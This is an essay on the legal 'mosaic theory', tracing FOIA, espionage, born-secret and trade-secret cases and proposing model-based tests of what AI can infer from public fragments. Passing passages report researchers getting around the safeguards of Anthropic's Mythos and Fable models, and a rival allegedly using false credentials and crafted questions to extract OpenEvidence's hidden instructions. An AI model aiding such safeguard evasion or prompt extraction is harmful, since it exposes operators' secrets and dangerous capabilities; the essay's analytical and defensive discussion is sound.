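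He also doubted that the list would give an accurate picture. The detainees were only some of the people questioned, so if the government had detained two people in Detroit and questioned a thousand in Chicago, the list would point terrorists to the wrong city. The department also had not justified withholding release dates. Arrest and release dates together would show the public how long the government had held people, and disclosing them would not necessarily name anyone. The department had itself publicly named several detainees. Its lawyers explained why those disclosures were safe, but no official had done so under oath.

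Sentelle had a strong argument about people with real connections to terrorism, since a complete and official list has obvious value. Tatel had the better argument about everyone else. Sorting the detainees into groups and explaining the groups to the judge in private would have taken the department little effort. But publishing only the names of the cleared detainees would carry some risk, because a former detainee whose name was missing would learn that the government still suspected him.

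### Two rulings on closed hearings

A year earlier, two appeals courts had disagreed about secrecy in the same investigation. The government had closed all deportation hearings of "special interest" detainees to the press and public, and newspapers sued under the First Amendment. The government defended the closures with a mosaic argument and a declaration by Dale Watson, a senior FBI counterterrorism official. Watson warned that evidence at a hearing could show how a person had entered the country or what had led investigators to them.

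In *Detroit Free Press v. Ashcroft*, the Sixth Circuit agreed that it should defer to the executive on terrorism, but held that the First Amendment forbids closing such hearings as a class. It worried that the mosaic argument had no obvious limit, since the government could use it to close any hearing, including a criminal trial. In *North Jersey Media Group v. Ashcroft*, the Third Circuit upheld the closures. It conceded that Watson's predictions were "to some degree speculative", but it would not lightly second-guess security concerns that seemed credible. The Supreme Court declined to hear the New Jersey case in 2003, so both rulings stood.

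The two courts largely agreed that scattered facts can reveal an investigation, but they disagreed about whether that possibility justified closing every hearing without a reason specific to each one. The Sixth Circuit's approach seems better, because the government could still ask to close a hearing where the evidence was sensitive. But under the Third Circuit's approach, the government did not have to explain which hearings those were, and an explanation in open court might itself have revealed sensitive information.

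### The FBI's search slips

The way an agency answers FOIA requests can reveal a secret. *FBI Can Withhold Sensitive FOIA Processing Records, DC District Court Rules* (Linhorst, 2017) describes the case of Ryan Shapiro, an MIT doctoral student who filed 58 requests about FBI investigations of animal-rights extremists. The FBI answered 42 of them by saying it had no records. FOIA allows that answer both when no records exist and when the records belong to a narrow class so sensitive that the FBI may treat them as non-existent. Shapiro then requested the FBI's internal search slips and processing notes from his earlier requests.

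In *Shapiro et al v. Department of Justice*, Judge Moss (2020) illustrated the difficulty with an imaginary suspect, Susan Smith, who thinks John Jones is an informant. She asks the FBI for all its records about Jones, and it says there are none. She then asks for the search slip from that request. The FBI can't say no slip exists, because everyone knows it makes one for every request. A slip listing Jones's informant file would expose him. A blacked-out slip would be nearly as bad, because there would be nothing to black out if the search had found nothing.

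The FBI's solution was to withhold all slips and notes from the past 25 years that concerned requests for investigative files. Moss rejected this in January 2016. He agreed that the problem was serious, but the FBI was withholding slips it admitted were not exempt so that it could "amass a haystack" in which to hide the sensitive ones. This would have worked, because requesters could draw inferences from a refusal only if the FBI released the harmless slips. But Congress had not created an exemption for harmless records that help hide sensitive ones.

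In March 2017 Moss accepted that the FBI could withhold records case by case. Linhorst reports that Moss saw Shapiro's slips as part of "a complex mosaic relating to ongoing FBI operations", on a subject that had attracted a very large number of requests. The pieces were more dangerous partly because Shapiro had been so thorough. Moss also let the FBI file a declaration that the requesters could not read. By December 2020 the case had produced seven rulings and fifteen FBI declarations, and Moss refused to allow a sixteenth declaration.

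Justia's *Shapiro v. Department of Justice* (2019) describes another suit, in which Shapiro asked for the FBI's records on the mosaic theory itself, including how the bureau might use it in FOIA cases. The trial court ruled for the FBI, but the D.C. Circuit reversed in 2019. According to the Department of Justice's *Shapiro v. DOJ* (2019), the FBI had not explained why files its first search marked as relevant turned out not to be, or how it knew that it had destroyed others. It also had not clearly explained the files whose numbers it had blacked out. The decision was about the quality of the search, not the mosaic theory, but the court required a proper reason for each file, which is more than most judges have required of an agency that claims its files form a mosaic.

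### The dispute over deference

Just Security notes that agencies relied on the theory more often after 2001. Pozen accepts the theory but wants judges to examine claims based on it more closely than precedent requires. The WNYC Studios radio interview *Sum of Its Parts* introduces his argument that the theory is by its nature especially prone to abuse.

Suppose an official swears that a hostile analyst could combine a budget table with other information and learn something about a secret programme. Unless the official names the other information or the secret, no evidence could show that the claim is wrong, which is what Pozen means by calling such claims unfalsifiable. The table may look trivial, but the theory predicts that, and if nobody has ever made the inference from similar tables, perhaps no analyst had the other pieces. Pozen also considers the theory's use overbroad, because the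 same claim would fit almost any document the agency holds.

He also argues that this use conflicts with FOIA's text and purpose. Congress told agencies to release the harmless parts of their records, but an agency can use the mosaic theory to argue that no part is harmless. Jaffer's distinction between description and argument implies that the agency still has to show that its own records combine to reveal something.

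Courts also have good reasons to defer to agencies. A judge sees the disputed records and perhaps a few affidavits, while an intelligence official may know what an adversary has already collected and which missing fact it is looking for. An agency can't always explain the inference in public without revealing it to the adversary. Mistaken release is also harder to correct than mistaken withholding, because a court can order a document released later but can't take it back once it is public. Congress endorsed some deference in 1974, when the legislators who settled FOIA's amended text said they expected courts to give substantial weight to agency affidavits about classified records. *Freedom of Information Act in Post-9/11 World* (2003) argues that more deference is appropriate and necessary, but only if the government first makes a showing of its own.

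These reasons support hearing the agency in private and giving weight to its experts' views. But they do not justify accepting an affidavit that fails to explain how the harmless pieces reveal the secret, because then the judge has no expert judgment to defer to. The Department of Justice guide cites a 2021 Seventh Circuit ruling that judges can assess national security claims using itemised lists of the withheld records, sworn statements and private review. In 1987 the D.C. Circuit held that a trial judge had been wrong to defer to an agency about information more than 35 years old when the agency had shown only that it followed the right procedure.

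Courts also hold requesters to a stricter standard than agencies. In 2013 some requesters won with what amounted to a mosaic argument of their own, after the CIA refused to confirm or deny having records on drone strikes. The D.C. Circuit read statements by the president, his counterterrorism adviser and the CIA director together, and found it implausible that the agency had no interest in the subject. But in *Leopold v. CIA* (2021) the same court held that requesters who rely on official statements in this way must show that the inference is certain. An agency, by contrast, can win by showing that a hostile reader might plausibly infer something.

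This has some logic, because an official confirmation can be more useful to an adversary than a strong suspicion. But it means a requester cannot obtain a document just by showing that a competent reader, or an AI model, can already work out what it contains.

### What a judge should ask, and what a model could check

These cases suggest several questions that a judge could put to the agency, in private where necessary.

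- What is the secret? "The focus and scope of the investigation" is too vague to test. "Which circuits the NSA monitored" is specific enough.
- What else would the reader need to know, and who is likely to know it? In *Halkin* it was the foreign organisation's own correspondence.
- What are the steps from the pieces to the secret? An official should set them out under oath, and lawyers should not fill the gaps afterwards.
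- Which of the requested items does the inference depend on? If there is a key piece, the agency can withhold it and release the rest. If the danger comes from the order or the dates, an edited list may be safe.
- How much of this is already public, and what would an official release add? The answer may be confirmation, or an assurance that the list is complete.
- Has the agency released similar items before, and why was that safe?

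An evaluator could check some of the answers by asking a model to infer the secret from the public record alone, then adding the requested documents and asking again. If the model succeeds about as often both times, the documents reveal little more to that model, and the agency needs some other reason to withhold them. If its success rate rises from 5 per cent to 60 per cent, the requester can hardly call the danger speculative. Either way, the agency would have made a testable prediction, which largely answers Pozen's objection. Removing documents one at a time could also show which of them the inference depends on.

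The test would work best for a claim like the one in *American Friends*, where the pieces were abstracts of research reports and the supposed secret was the direction of military research. The detainee case would be harder to test, because the danger came from what terrorists privately knew about their own members. The evaluator could give the model an invented membership list and see what it inferred by comparing the list with the detainee information, but the result would depend on how realistic the list was. No such test can measure how much official confirmation would help an adversary who already suspects the truth. If today's model fails to infer the secret, that is also weak evidence that a specialist with a better model would fail in three years' time.

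The evaluator would need clearance and an approved computer system. The judge or a court-appointed neutral expert should settle the wording of the question before anyone sees the results, because otherwise either side could keep rephrasing it until the model gave the answer that side wanted. The "logical and plausible" standard does not require agencies to run such a test. In the D.C. Circuit, where judges may not read the documents once an affidavit is good enough, a judge would probably have to find the affidavit inadequate before ordering the test.

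## Who can be stopped from assembling public facts

An agency that wins a FOIA case can withhold the document, but the requester is still free to work out its contents from public sources and publish them. Preventing that takes a different legal power, which the US government has for nuclear weapons but mostly lacks for other subjects.

The leading case is the Second Circuit's *United States v. Heine* (1945). Heine was a German-born American who had run car plants in Germany for Ford. In 1940 Volkswagen asked him to find out what he could about the American car and aircraft industries. He read magazines, newspapers and technical catalogues, wrote to aircraft manufacturers, and talked to one or two factory employees and to attendants at the New York World's Fair. He condensed what he learned into reports on which aircraft the United States was making, where, and with how many workers, and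 mailed them to addresses in New York and Lima to be forwarded to Germany. A jury convicted him of conspiring to violate the Espionage Act, which made it a crime to send a foreign government "information relating to the national defense" with reason to believe that it would injure the United States or help the other country.

Judge Learned Hand, writing for the court, reversed that conviction. The army and navy had never asked the manufacturers to keep these facts secret, and Hand treated that as consent to their spread. He reasoned that if Heine could lawfully publish the facts at home, he could lawfully send them abroad. It made no difference that Heine had "combed it out, arranged it and compressed it into convenient form", because the Act concerned the substance of the information and not how easy it was to use. Hand also worried that, since almost everything in a modern economy helps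 in a war, a broader reading might make it a crime to send a railway map to a Frenchman.

The court upheld Heine's other conviction, for conspiring to break the law that requires agents of foreign governments to register. The government could therefore punish him for secretly working for Germany, but not for assembling information that any American could lawfully read.

Someone who has a model condense a thousand published articles about chip factories is doing roughly what Heine did, and the ruling protects them. It is less clear whether it protects someone whose model infers something the government is trying to hide. Heine's reports were a bare compilation in Quist's sense, and Hand relied on the fact that the services had left all of the information open. He did not have to decide whether the law protects a reader who deduces a guarded fact from unguarded ones. That reader's motive would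 matter a good deal. The Supreme Court held in *Gorin v. United States* (1941), according to the summary in U.S. Reports, that the Act requires guilty knowledge and bad faith, so a scholar who publishes such a deduction openly is much safer than one who sends it to a foreign ministry.

### The exception for nuclear weapons

Restricted Data is nuclear information that US law treats as classified from the moment it exists, whoever produced it. The Atomic Energy Act, which Congress passed in 1946 and rewrote in 1954, defines it as all data about the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material such as plutonium, and the use of that material to produce energy. The definition excludes only data that the government has declassified. Quist's *Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act* describes the 1946 Act and its successor as the only US statutes to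 set up a programme for restricting the spread of information.

Nuclear information can be secret even if no official has decided that it is and the government does not own or control it. Lawyers call such information "born secret". But in *Classification of Compilations of Information*, Quist remarked that classifying nuclear information is generally futile if the government can't control its spread.

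It is a crime to communicate Restricted Data with intent to injure the United States or to give an advantage to another country, as Mark and Scher explain in *Governing AI R&D* (2025). According to Zhang and Henderson's *AI “Born Secret”?*, it is also a crime to communicate the data with reason to believe that someone will use it to injure the United States. The Attorney General can ask a court to stop anyone who is about to break the law.

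In 1976, John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton undergraduate, designed an atomic bomb on paper using only public information. He called himself a below-average physics student and argued that if he could do it, almost any intelligent person could, so the government needed to guard plutonium better. The government classified his work and made it illegal to distribute.

Three years later Howard Morland, a writer, interviewed scientists and Energy Department employees and put together an explanation of how a hydrogen bomb works. *The Progressive*, a political magazine, planned to publish it as "The H-Bomb Secret: How We Got It—Why We're Telling It". The government sued to stop publication, this time applying the mosaic theory to a writer instead of a file. According to Zhang and Henderson, it accepted that the underlying science was public but argued that the danger lay in explaining "certain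 concepts never heretofore disclosed in conjunction with one another".

Courts presume that an order forbidding publication in advance, known as a prior restraint, is unconstitutional. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop the *New York Times* from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of the Vietnam War. Under the test from that case, the government must show that publication will surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage. In *United States v. Progressive*, Judge Warren of the federal district court in Wisconsin thought the hydrogen bomb article met this test and granted a preliminary injunction. He reasoned that the First Amendment could not be so absolute that it protected information capable of destroying everything, including free speech.

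The injunction lasted about six months. Then a newspaper, the *Press Connection*, printed a letter containing much of the same information. The government dropped the case, and *The Progressive* published the article.

Morland's sources were about as open as Heine's. The cases came out differently partly because the Atomic Energy Act covers whole subjects, whether or not anyone has tried to keep the facts secret. Morland had also done what Quist called expert compiling. His work would have given readers a conclusion that, according to the government, nobody had published, while Heine had only organized facts already in circulation.

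The lawsuit may have helped other people find the secret. By telling a court that the article contained Restricted Data, the government confirmed that Morland had got at least some of it right, which he could not have proved himself. Anyone who repeated his research now knew that it could uncover real secrets, and the injunction did not bind them. Criminal prosecutions have a similar drawback. Mark and Scher note that proving in public that someone disclosed a secret can disclose more of it. No higher court reviewed Warren's ruling, so other courts need not follow it. It is still the only ruling to test the born-secret doctrine directly against the First Amendment.

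### Whether a model can be "born secret"

Zhang and Henderson of Princeton argue that the doctrine may already apply to language models. Whether information is Restricted Data does not depend on its source. If a model assembles public physics into instructions for a nuclear weapon, the answer is as much Restricted Data as Morland's article was. They see a high chance that a court would find a violation. The Energy Secretary or the Nuclear Regulatory Commission could also subpoena a developer to evaluate what its model produces.

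They go further for open weights, which anyone can download and run. If people can retrieve nuclear secrets from the weights, then the weights, or the part that holds the information, might be born secret as soon as training puts the information there. A company that keeps its weights private can filter the model's answers, so perhaps only the answers would be secret.

The argument about answers fits the statute well, but the argument about weights depends on what "retrieve" means. If a model has memorised a passage about weapon design, its weights contain the data in some form. But a model might have learned only general physics and derive the design when asked. Its weights would then not contain Restricted Data, just as a physics graduate's memory doesn't, even though the answer is equally dangerous. Zhang and Henderson want government evaluations to cover AI systems that could reconstruct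 nuclear secrets through their own research, and say these systems raise the question of when a synthesis becomes classified.

The intent requirement is a bigger obstacle. No AI company means to injure the United States, so a case would have to rest on "reason to believe". Zhang and Henderson note that Warren seems to have inferred the magazine's reason to believe from the danger of the article. They add that a developer makes this inference easier when it warns the public about nuclear risks from its models, as Anthropic did in 2024.

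This stretches the statute. A company that says future models may be dangerous has not said that anyone will use a particular piece of data to harm the country, and it may never have seen the answer in question. The claim would be stronger if a lab tested its models with the government, as Anthropic has done with the US nuclear security agency, found a serious problem, and released the weights anyway. But that would give labs a reason not to test, because a lab that hadn't tested would have a better defence. Zhang and Henderson propose clear federal thresholds and a regular evaluation process, which would reduce that incentive if the process applied to every lab above a certain size.

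The First Amendment would probably help the user more than the developer. Mark and Scher expect courts to protect the text that people produce with a model, and training algorithms, which engineers write for one another to read. They do not expect the same protection for weights, because nobody uses trillions of numbers to express an idea to another person. If they are right, the government could block the release of weights more easily than the publication of an article, although weights fit the definition of Restricted Data less well. No appeals court has ruled on either point.

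In practice, a developer with a closed model can reduce its exposure to the doctrine by filtering nuclear questions. A developer of open weights has no such option, and nobody can recall the weights once people have copied them. Zhang and Henderson end by doubting whether restricting information is the right tool. They suggest that if ordinary people have models that can reconstruct nuclear secrets, governments should concentrate more on later steps. For a bomb, that would presumably mean guarding the plutonium, as Phillips wanted.

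### What reaches private AI research

AI has no equivalent of Restricted Data. Ordinary classification requires government control of the information, which the government lacks over research a lab does on its own account. Mark and Scher find no existing authority for an agency to classify such research. Congress would have to create that authority, and even then an order forbidding a researcher to publish would be a prior restraint. To justify the order, the government would need hard evidence of damage, which Mark and Scher thought it did not have in September 2025. University research would get the strongest protection, while a court might treat a company's research as a less protected form of speech.

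They nevertheless see the Atomic Energy Act as the best model for a new statute. They partly acknowledge a weakness in the comparison. Someone who learns how to build a bomb still needs material that is very hard to get. Computing power is also a barrier, but companies sell it by the hour. Controlling AI would therefore depend more on secrecy than controlling the bomb ever did.

The government can also restrict researchers who consent. A lab that takes a defence contract may accept classification and review before publication, and an employee with a security clearance can give up the right to publish, as Marchetti did at the CIA. Neither arrangement affects an outsider who reaches the same result.

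Patent law lets the government silence an inventor who has signed no contract, but only if the inventor applies for a patent. A 1917 statute first allowed the Commissioner of Patents to keep certain private inventions secret. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the Patent Office can order an applicant not to disclose an invention if a defence agency concludes that disclosure would harm national security, even when the government has no stake in the work. The order lasts a year, and the office can renew it. These orders don't apply to a lab that keeps its training method to itself, or to a rival who works out the method independently and publishes it without applying for a patent.

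Export controls reach much more private work. The Commerce Department can require a licence before a company sends controlled technology abroad or shares it with a foreign national inside the United States. On June 12, 2026, it applied these rules to finished AI models, according to *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Mayer Brown. In a letter, the department required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person, including its own foreign employees, access to its Mythos and Fable models. The letter reportedly followed a warning from another US company that researchers had found a way around the models' safeguards, exposing the models' ability to find and exploit software flaws. Anthropic could not screen out foreigners at short notice, so it switched the models off for everyone.

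Two weeks later Commerce let certain trusted partners use Mythos. It lifted the controls the following week, after Anthropic agreed to conditions, which according to DW included detecting and addressing security risks. S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export control bureau, told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed the letter and did not need to.

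The law firm Mayer Brown doubted the letter's legal basis. The department had never before treated a model itself, rather than its weights or source code, as controlled technology. It had also advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely, without receiving the code, is not an export. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the letter.

Even a lawful version of that letter would not stop anyone from combining published papers, because the export regulations exclude published information, apart from some encryption software. Information counts as published once the public can get it and share it freely, for example from a journal, a website or an open conference. The regulations also exclude research results that the researchers intend to publish and have not agreed to restrict. So a lab might need a licence to explain an unpublished method to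 one engineer in Shanghai, but not to post the method on its website. Someone who reconstructs a controlled method from public sources can also post it without a licence.

### The 2026 pause in cryptography research

In late 2026 the government got much of the effect of classification by asking. While testing unreleased models, researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, according to a joint statement that Anthropic (2026) published on December 5. They told the government and consulted it about what to disclose and when.

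Two unnamed sources told Reuters that the NSA had asked Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their AI-powered cryptography research, and that all three had done so (Geo News, *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work*, 2026). VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, was less sure that every lab had complied. He also reported that the administration had privately rejected or pulled back several models, and compared the arrangement to a secret regulatory regime. Conner (2026) pointed out in *The Many Open Questions* that, as of October, the administration had not published the framework it used for model releases.

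The NSA was also considering stricter rules that would require security clearances for sensitive cryptography work in the AI industry, give the agency a first look at significant code-breaking results, and limit what commercial users can do with models in this area. Reuters could not establish whether the rules would be formal requirements or who would enforce them. The government rarely uses clearances to restrict theoretical science. In the 1990s, it tried and failed to control the export and use of strong encryption. Daniel Bernstein, who fought those controls, persuaded a federal court that his encryption code was a form of speech, although Mark and Scher note that the litigation left no binding precedent.

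Mandatory rules would face the same problems as other attempts to classify private research, but the government would have better evidence than it had in 2025. A working attack on encryption that banks rely on is a specific and serious harm. The government would find it harder to show that the harm is irreparable, because users can move to newer standards without the same weaknesses. OpenAI and Anthropic plan to move their own systems in the first half of 2027. The secrecy would therefore only need to last until enough others have moved.

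It may not hold that long. Two companies found such weaknesses separately within a few months, which suggests a third could. Christopher Soghoian, a security expert, told Reuters that foreign AI companies would do the research that Americans could not, and that "there is no way to maintain a monopoly over math". One source said the pause had already set Anthropic back nearly two months, when some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. The other source said some foreign cryptographers might have their own work classified and lose access to it. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, nonetheless thought the government was right to make these decisions about encryption.

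Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* that the labs have not published their methods. But the labs did say that the weaknesses are real, lie in the mathematics and do not affect the newer standards. A rival therefore knows that the weaknesses are worth searching for and has some idea where not to look. The labs could hardly have avoided revealing this, since people won't replace a working system without being told why.

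Withholding research can also reveal information. In 1940, before the government took any interest in censorship, American physicists agreed to hold back papers on nuclear fission. *Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act* recounts that a Soviet physicist noticed how few articles on the atomic nucleus were appearing in American journals and concluded that the United States had made the subject secret. Holding back the papers was still useful. One of them reported that graphite would work well in a reactor. German scientists made the same measurement, got it wrong and turned to heavy water, which they never had enough of.

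### When a combination of public techniques is a trade secret

A lab can't classify information, so its main remedy against a rival that has signed no contract with it is trade secret law, which sometimes protects a combination even when every part is public. *Classification of Compilations of Information* quotes case law that requires the parts to form a "unified process" whose unique combination gives its owner a competitive advantage. Common workshop practices don't qualify unless combining them took some special insight.

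An AI training recipe could pass this test even if it uses only published techniques. The lab might have spent a year learning which ones work well together, in what order to apply them and at what settings, which would make the selection its own work. But a list of techniques that any competent engineer would try first is not a secret, even if the lab guards it carefully.

The Supreme Court explained in *Kewanee Oil v. Bicron* (1974) why rivals remain free to find the combination themselves. A patent gives its owner a monopoly, but only for a limited time and only in exchange for publishing the invention. If trade secret law also shut out independent inventors, a company could keep a monopoly indefinitely without publishing anything.

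A rival can still be liable for how it obtains information. In February 2025 OpenEvidence, which makes an AI search tool for doctors, sued its competitor Pathway Medical in federal court in Massachusetts. It alleged that Pathway had used someone else's medical credentials to enter the system, then asked questions designed to make it reveal its hidden instructions. Such instructions could be a combination secret even if each sentence is ordinary. The alleged use of false credentials matters because misrepresentation is an improper means of acquiring a trade secret. A rival who asked the same questions from an honest account could argue that this was reverse engineering, though it might still be breaking the terms of service.

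Collecting public answers in bulk can also be unlawful. Compulife sells software for comparing life insurance prices and let anyone request quotes on its website. Competitors used a bot to collect millions of them. In *Compulife Software v. Newman* (2020), the Eleventh Circuit held that taking enough quotes could amount to taking the secret database behind them, even though each quote was public. The same reasoning might apply to a rival who sends a lab's model millions of questions to copy it, but it would be much harder to apply to one who only reads the lab's papers.

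AI models threaten the combination itself by reconstructing it from public information. A combination loses protection if others can readily ascertain it, which depends largely on how much it costs to find. Suppose a lab has tested 30 published techniques and found six that work unusually well together. There are 593,775 ways to choose six techniques from 30, so a rival cannot test them all. But suppose a model can use all the field's published research to narrow these to 20 likely sets. If each set costs $500 to test, the rival can try all 20 for $10,000, and a judge could reasonably call the combination readily ascertainable. If each test costs $500,000, trying all 20 costs $10 million, and the lab still has a secret worth defending in court.

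This argument will appeal most to defendants who did steal something. Someone caught with a copied recipe can ask a model to derive it from public papers and then tell the court that the theft made no difference. The court should examine such a demonstration closely, because the lawyers who wrote the prompt already knew the answer, the model's training data may include material that came out after the theft, and the right answer may have been one of 50 the model proposed. California's definition of a trade secret leaves out "readily ascertainable", so under state law the defendant has to argue as a defence that the information was readily ascertainable.

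A court asks whether the combination was secret when the defendant took it, so better models in 2028 do not excuse a theft in 2026. They can shorten an injunction, however. Under the uniform statute that most states have adopted, a court can end the injunction once the secret no longer exists, although it may keep the order in force long enough to cancel the thief's head start.

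## How to test what a model can infer from public fragments

A lab or agency can test whether someone could piece its secret together from public material by giving a reader that material and checking what the reader works out. The CIA did this with human readers in 1951 to find out how much the Soviet Union could learn about American forces from open sources. A Yale historian and 15 researchers did the work that summer. According to Kent's *The Yale Report*, a history by a CIA official who worked on the agency's estimates, they worked 99 person-weeks, used only unclassified print, and produced 627 pages on the size, weapons and locations of US forces.

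Kent guessed that about 90 per cent of the report was correct. President Truman then told journalists that newspapers and magazines had revealed 95 per cent of the country's secret information. Kent was estimating precision, the share of a reader's answers that are right, while Truman was talking about recall, the share of all possible answers that the reader finds. If a team makes 100 statements about a country with 1,000 secrets and gets 90 right, its precision is 90 per cent and its recall is 9 per cent.

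Also, officials had already released nearly everything the team found, so little of the report was inference. The team did correctly identify the Navy's first unit able to deliver an atomic weapon, a fact the Navy had classified. But for the most closely guarded number, the size of the nuclear stockpile, the team could only give a range of 600 to 2,400 bombs.

### Separating inference from lucky guesses

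The obvious way to score a model is to ask it questions about the secret's holder and count the correct answers. Al Ameen (2026), in *Reading Is Not Leaking*, shows that this count mixes three quantities:

score = leakage rate × reading accuracy + lucky guesses

The leakage rate is the share of private questions whose answers the public record states or entails, so it does not depend on the reader. Reading accuracy is the share of those answerable questions that a given reader gets right. Lucky guesses are correct answers to the remaining questions, measured as a share of all questions.

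Suppose an evaluator asks 100 questions and the public record supports answers to 40 of them. The model answers 30 of those 40 correctly and guesses correctly on 15 of the other 60. The leakage rate is 40 per cent and the reading accuracy is 75 per cent, so the score is 0.40 × 0.75 + 0.15, or 45 per cent. But the model inferred only 30 of its 45 correct answers from the record. A better model might answer 38 of the 40 correctly and decline to answer the other 60. It would score 38 per cent and look less dangerous, even though it inferred more from the record.

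In Al Ameen's study, guessing without reading anything got more answers right than any of the four language models tested. The study used 128 questions that a competitor might ask about 16 invented firms, which gave 1,842 answers to score. Always guessing the most common answer got 479 right. The best model got 212, partly because the models were instructed not to answer without enough evidence. Many of the correct guesses were on questions like whether an acquisition is pending. The answer is usually no, and firms do not announce when this is the case.

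For 56 of the 128 questions, none of the six readers in the study (the four models and two versions of Al Ameen's own software) gave a correct answer for any firm. That number was 61 before Al Ameen added the sixth reader, so the record may also contain answers to some of the remaining 56. The study therefore did not measure the leakage rate. Measuring it would require a person to check whether the record supports an answer to each question.

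Al Ameen measured reading accuracy more directly by writing 235 true facts into extra articles about the firms, and the models found between 51 and 73 per cent of them. But each article stated its fact plainly, whereas the mosaic theory concerns facts that no single document states. The firms were also invented, while real companies have messier records, and some answers about them may be easier or harder to guess. The formula is more useful than the percentages. An evaluator can apply it by asking the same questions without the documents, to see how many the model gets right anyway, and by having someone check that the documents support the other correct answers.

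### Marginal disclosure and the order of release

A new item's marginal disclosure is the chance that a model correctly infers the secret with the item, minus the chance without it. An evaluator can measure this, and a court could use the same test. If a model infers the secret in 12 of 100 attempts from the existing record and in 47 of 100 with a new paper added, the paper's marginal disclosure is 35 percentage points.

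The US military made a similar before-and-after comparison during the Vietnam War. As Al Ameen recounts, an audit found that routine flight filings had let an adversary anticipate a third of bombing missions. After the military changed its procedures, the share fell to one in twenty.

The result for a single item can depend on what else is already public. Suppose a lab wants to hide how much computing power it used to train a model. Anyone can calculate this from the number of chips, the speed of each chip and the number of days they ran. Assume for simplicity that a reader with all three figures always gets the answer and a reader with one or two never does. The facilities team publishes the number of chips, then the purchasing team names the chip, and the chance of a correct inference stays at zero both times. When a researcher later mentions in a talk that training took 90 days, the chance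 rises to 100 per cent.

The number of days therefore has a marginal disclosure of 100 points, and the other two figures have none. If the researcher had spoken first, the number of days would have scored zero, and whichever figure came last would have scored 100. The risk is greater if nobody coordinates, because all three could test their own figures against the public record on the same morning, correctly get zero, and publish that afternoon. The lab can avoid this by testing the three releases together and holding back the figure least useful to the public. *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts* (2025) describes the same problem in systems of several AI agents, where harmless answers from different agents could together reveal something sensitive.

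Duplicate records cause the opposite problem. Al Ameen invented 16 people and stored two facts about each, their number of children and their email provider, with two separate records of each fact. Deleting one record of each fact left all 32 facts recoverable. Deleting both stopped the software from reading any of them, though guessing the most common answer still got 22 right. An evaluator who removed one record at a time would have given every record a marginal disclosure of zero.

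A score of zero can therefore mean that an item is harmless, that it would help reveal the secret only once other pieces are public, or that the public record already reveals the secret. To tell these apart, the evaluator should test the item against today's public record, test it again with everything the secret's holder expects to release later, and check whether the model can infer the secret without the item.

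Each test needs many attempts because a model's answers vary between runs. When Al Ameen added neutral sentences that should have changed nothing, the models recovered between 10 and 33 secrets they had previously missed. If a model succeeds in 6 of 20 attempts without a document and 8 of 20 with it, the difference could easily be due to chance.

### Testing documents before release

Rollings and Oard (2025), in *Characterizing Mosaicing Inference Risk*, come closest to a working test for officials who review documents. They begin with a real failure, in which the government released a classified 1987 message to Colin Powell twice, with different passages blacked out. One version mentioned Egypt and its debts, while the other hid the references to Egypt but left in a question about whether US aircraft carriers in the Mediterranean were nuclear-powered. A reader who compared the two and remembered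 a 1984 newspaper report about a nuclear-powered ship using the Suez Canal could work out that the United States was considering debt relief in return for passage.

Rollings and Oard took 4,000 questions that each require facts from two Wikipedia paragraphs. For example, one paragraph might say that Jack Lemmon was the lead actor in *The Apartment*, and another might say that the film won the award for best lead actor. They treated one of the two paragraphs as a document under review and gave the model nine other paragraphs as the public record. If the model answered correctly, they called the secret exposed. They then removed the reviewed paragraph's sentences one at a time. If removing one sentence made the model fail, they called the exposure reducible.

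The strongest system, a specialised question-answering program called Beam Retriever, inferred 2,722 of the 4,000 secrets. Removing a single sentence could prevent only 639 of those inferences. In the other 2,083 cases, the answer may have come from the program's training, from the public paragraphs, or from any one of several sentences in the reviewed paragraph. Withholding more of the reviewed paragraph would help only if the answer came from there. Running the program without that paragraph would help identify those cases.

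The second experiment, on a database of linked facts, did separate these cases. Of 150 secrets, the programs could infer 21 from the public facts alone and could not infer 46 even with all the facts. Protecting another 35 would have required withholding more than one fact. For the remaining 48, about a third, withholding a single fact changed whether at least one program could infer the secret. That number rose to 72 of 150 when the secrets clustered around the same subjects, as real secrets often do.

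A model that is good at inferring secrets may not be good at choosing what to redact. When Rollings and Oard asked GPT-4o which sentence to remove, it chose a useful one in 54 per cent of the cases where one existed, which was no better than chance. Removing sentences one at a time worked better, but mainly against the model used in the test. Removing the sentences whose absence stopped GPT-4o gave only 45 per cent of the possible protection against Beam Retriever, and removing those whose absence stopped Beam Retriever gave 29 per cent against GPT-4o. An agency that redacts a document until its own model can no longer infer the secret may therefore have done little to stop other models from inferring it.

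### Linking scattered facts to people

The best evidence that models can assemble fragments comes from studies of anonymous records, where researchers can often check the answer. In *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026) repeated a well-known test on film ratings that Netflix had published without names. They gave two general-purpose models, GPT-5 and Claude 4.5, a few of one user's ratings, with some of the stars and dates altered, and asked them to find that user among 1,000. With eight ratings, both models and an older hand-built algorithm succeeded at least 97 per cent of the time. With four, GPT-5 found 94.8 per cent of users and Claude 4.5 found 97.3 per cent, slightly better than the algorithm's 90.5 to 91.8 per cent, which varied with its settings. The only large gain was GPT-5's with two ratings, when it found 79.2 per cent of users, compared with 56.0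 to 60.2 per cent for the algorithm and 53.3 per cent for Claude 4.5. Both models also saved effort, because they worked from ordinary written instructions instead of a hand-built algorithm.

Ko and colleagues also built a benchmark, InferLink, that fits the mosaic theory unusually well. Each of its 180 tests has two tables of ten records, with exactly one person in both, and the researchers removed any scenario that a reader could solve from one table alone. A random guess at the matching pair would be right one time in 100. When asked to find anyone who appeared in both tables, Claude 4.5 succeeded 92 per cent of the time and GPT-5 85 per cent. When asked for an ordinary business analysis, Claude 4.5 still identified the person in 77 per cent of cases and GPT-5 in 13 per cent. However, the tables were tiny and contained no near-identical people whom a model might mix up.

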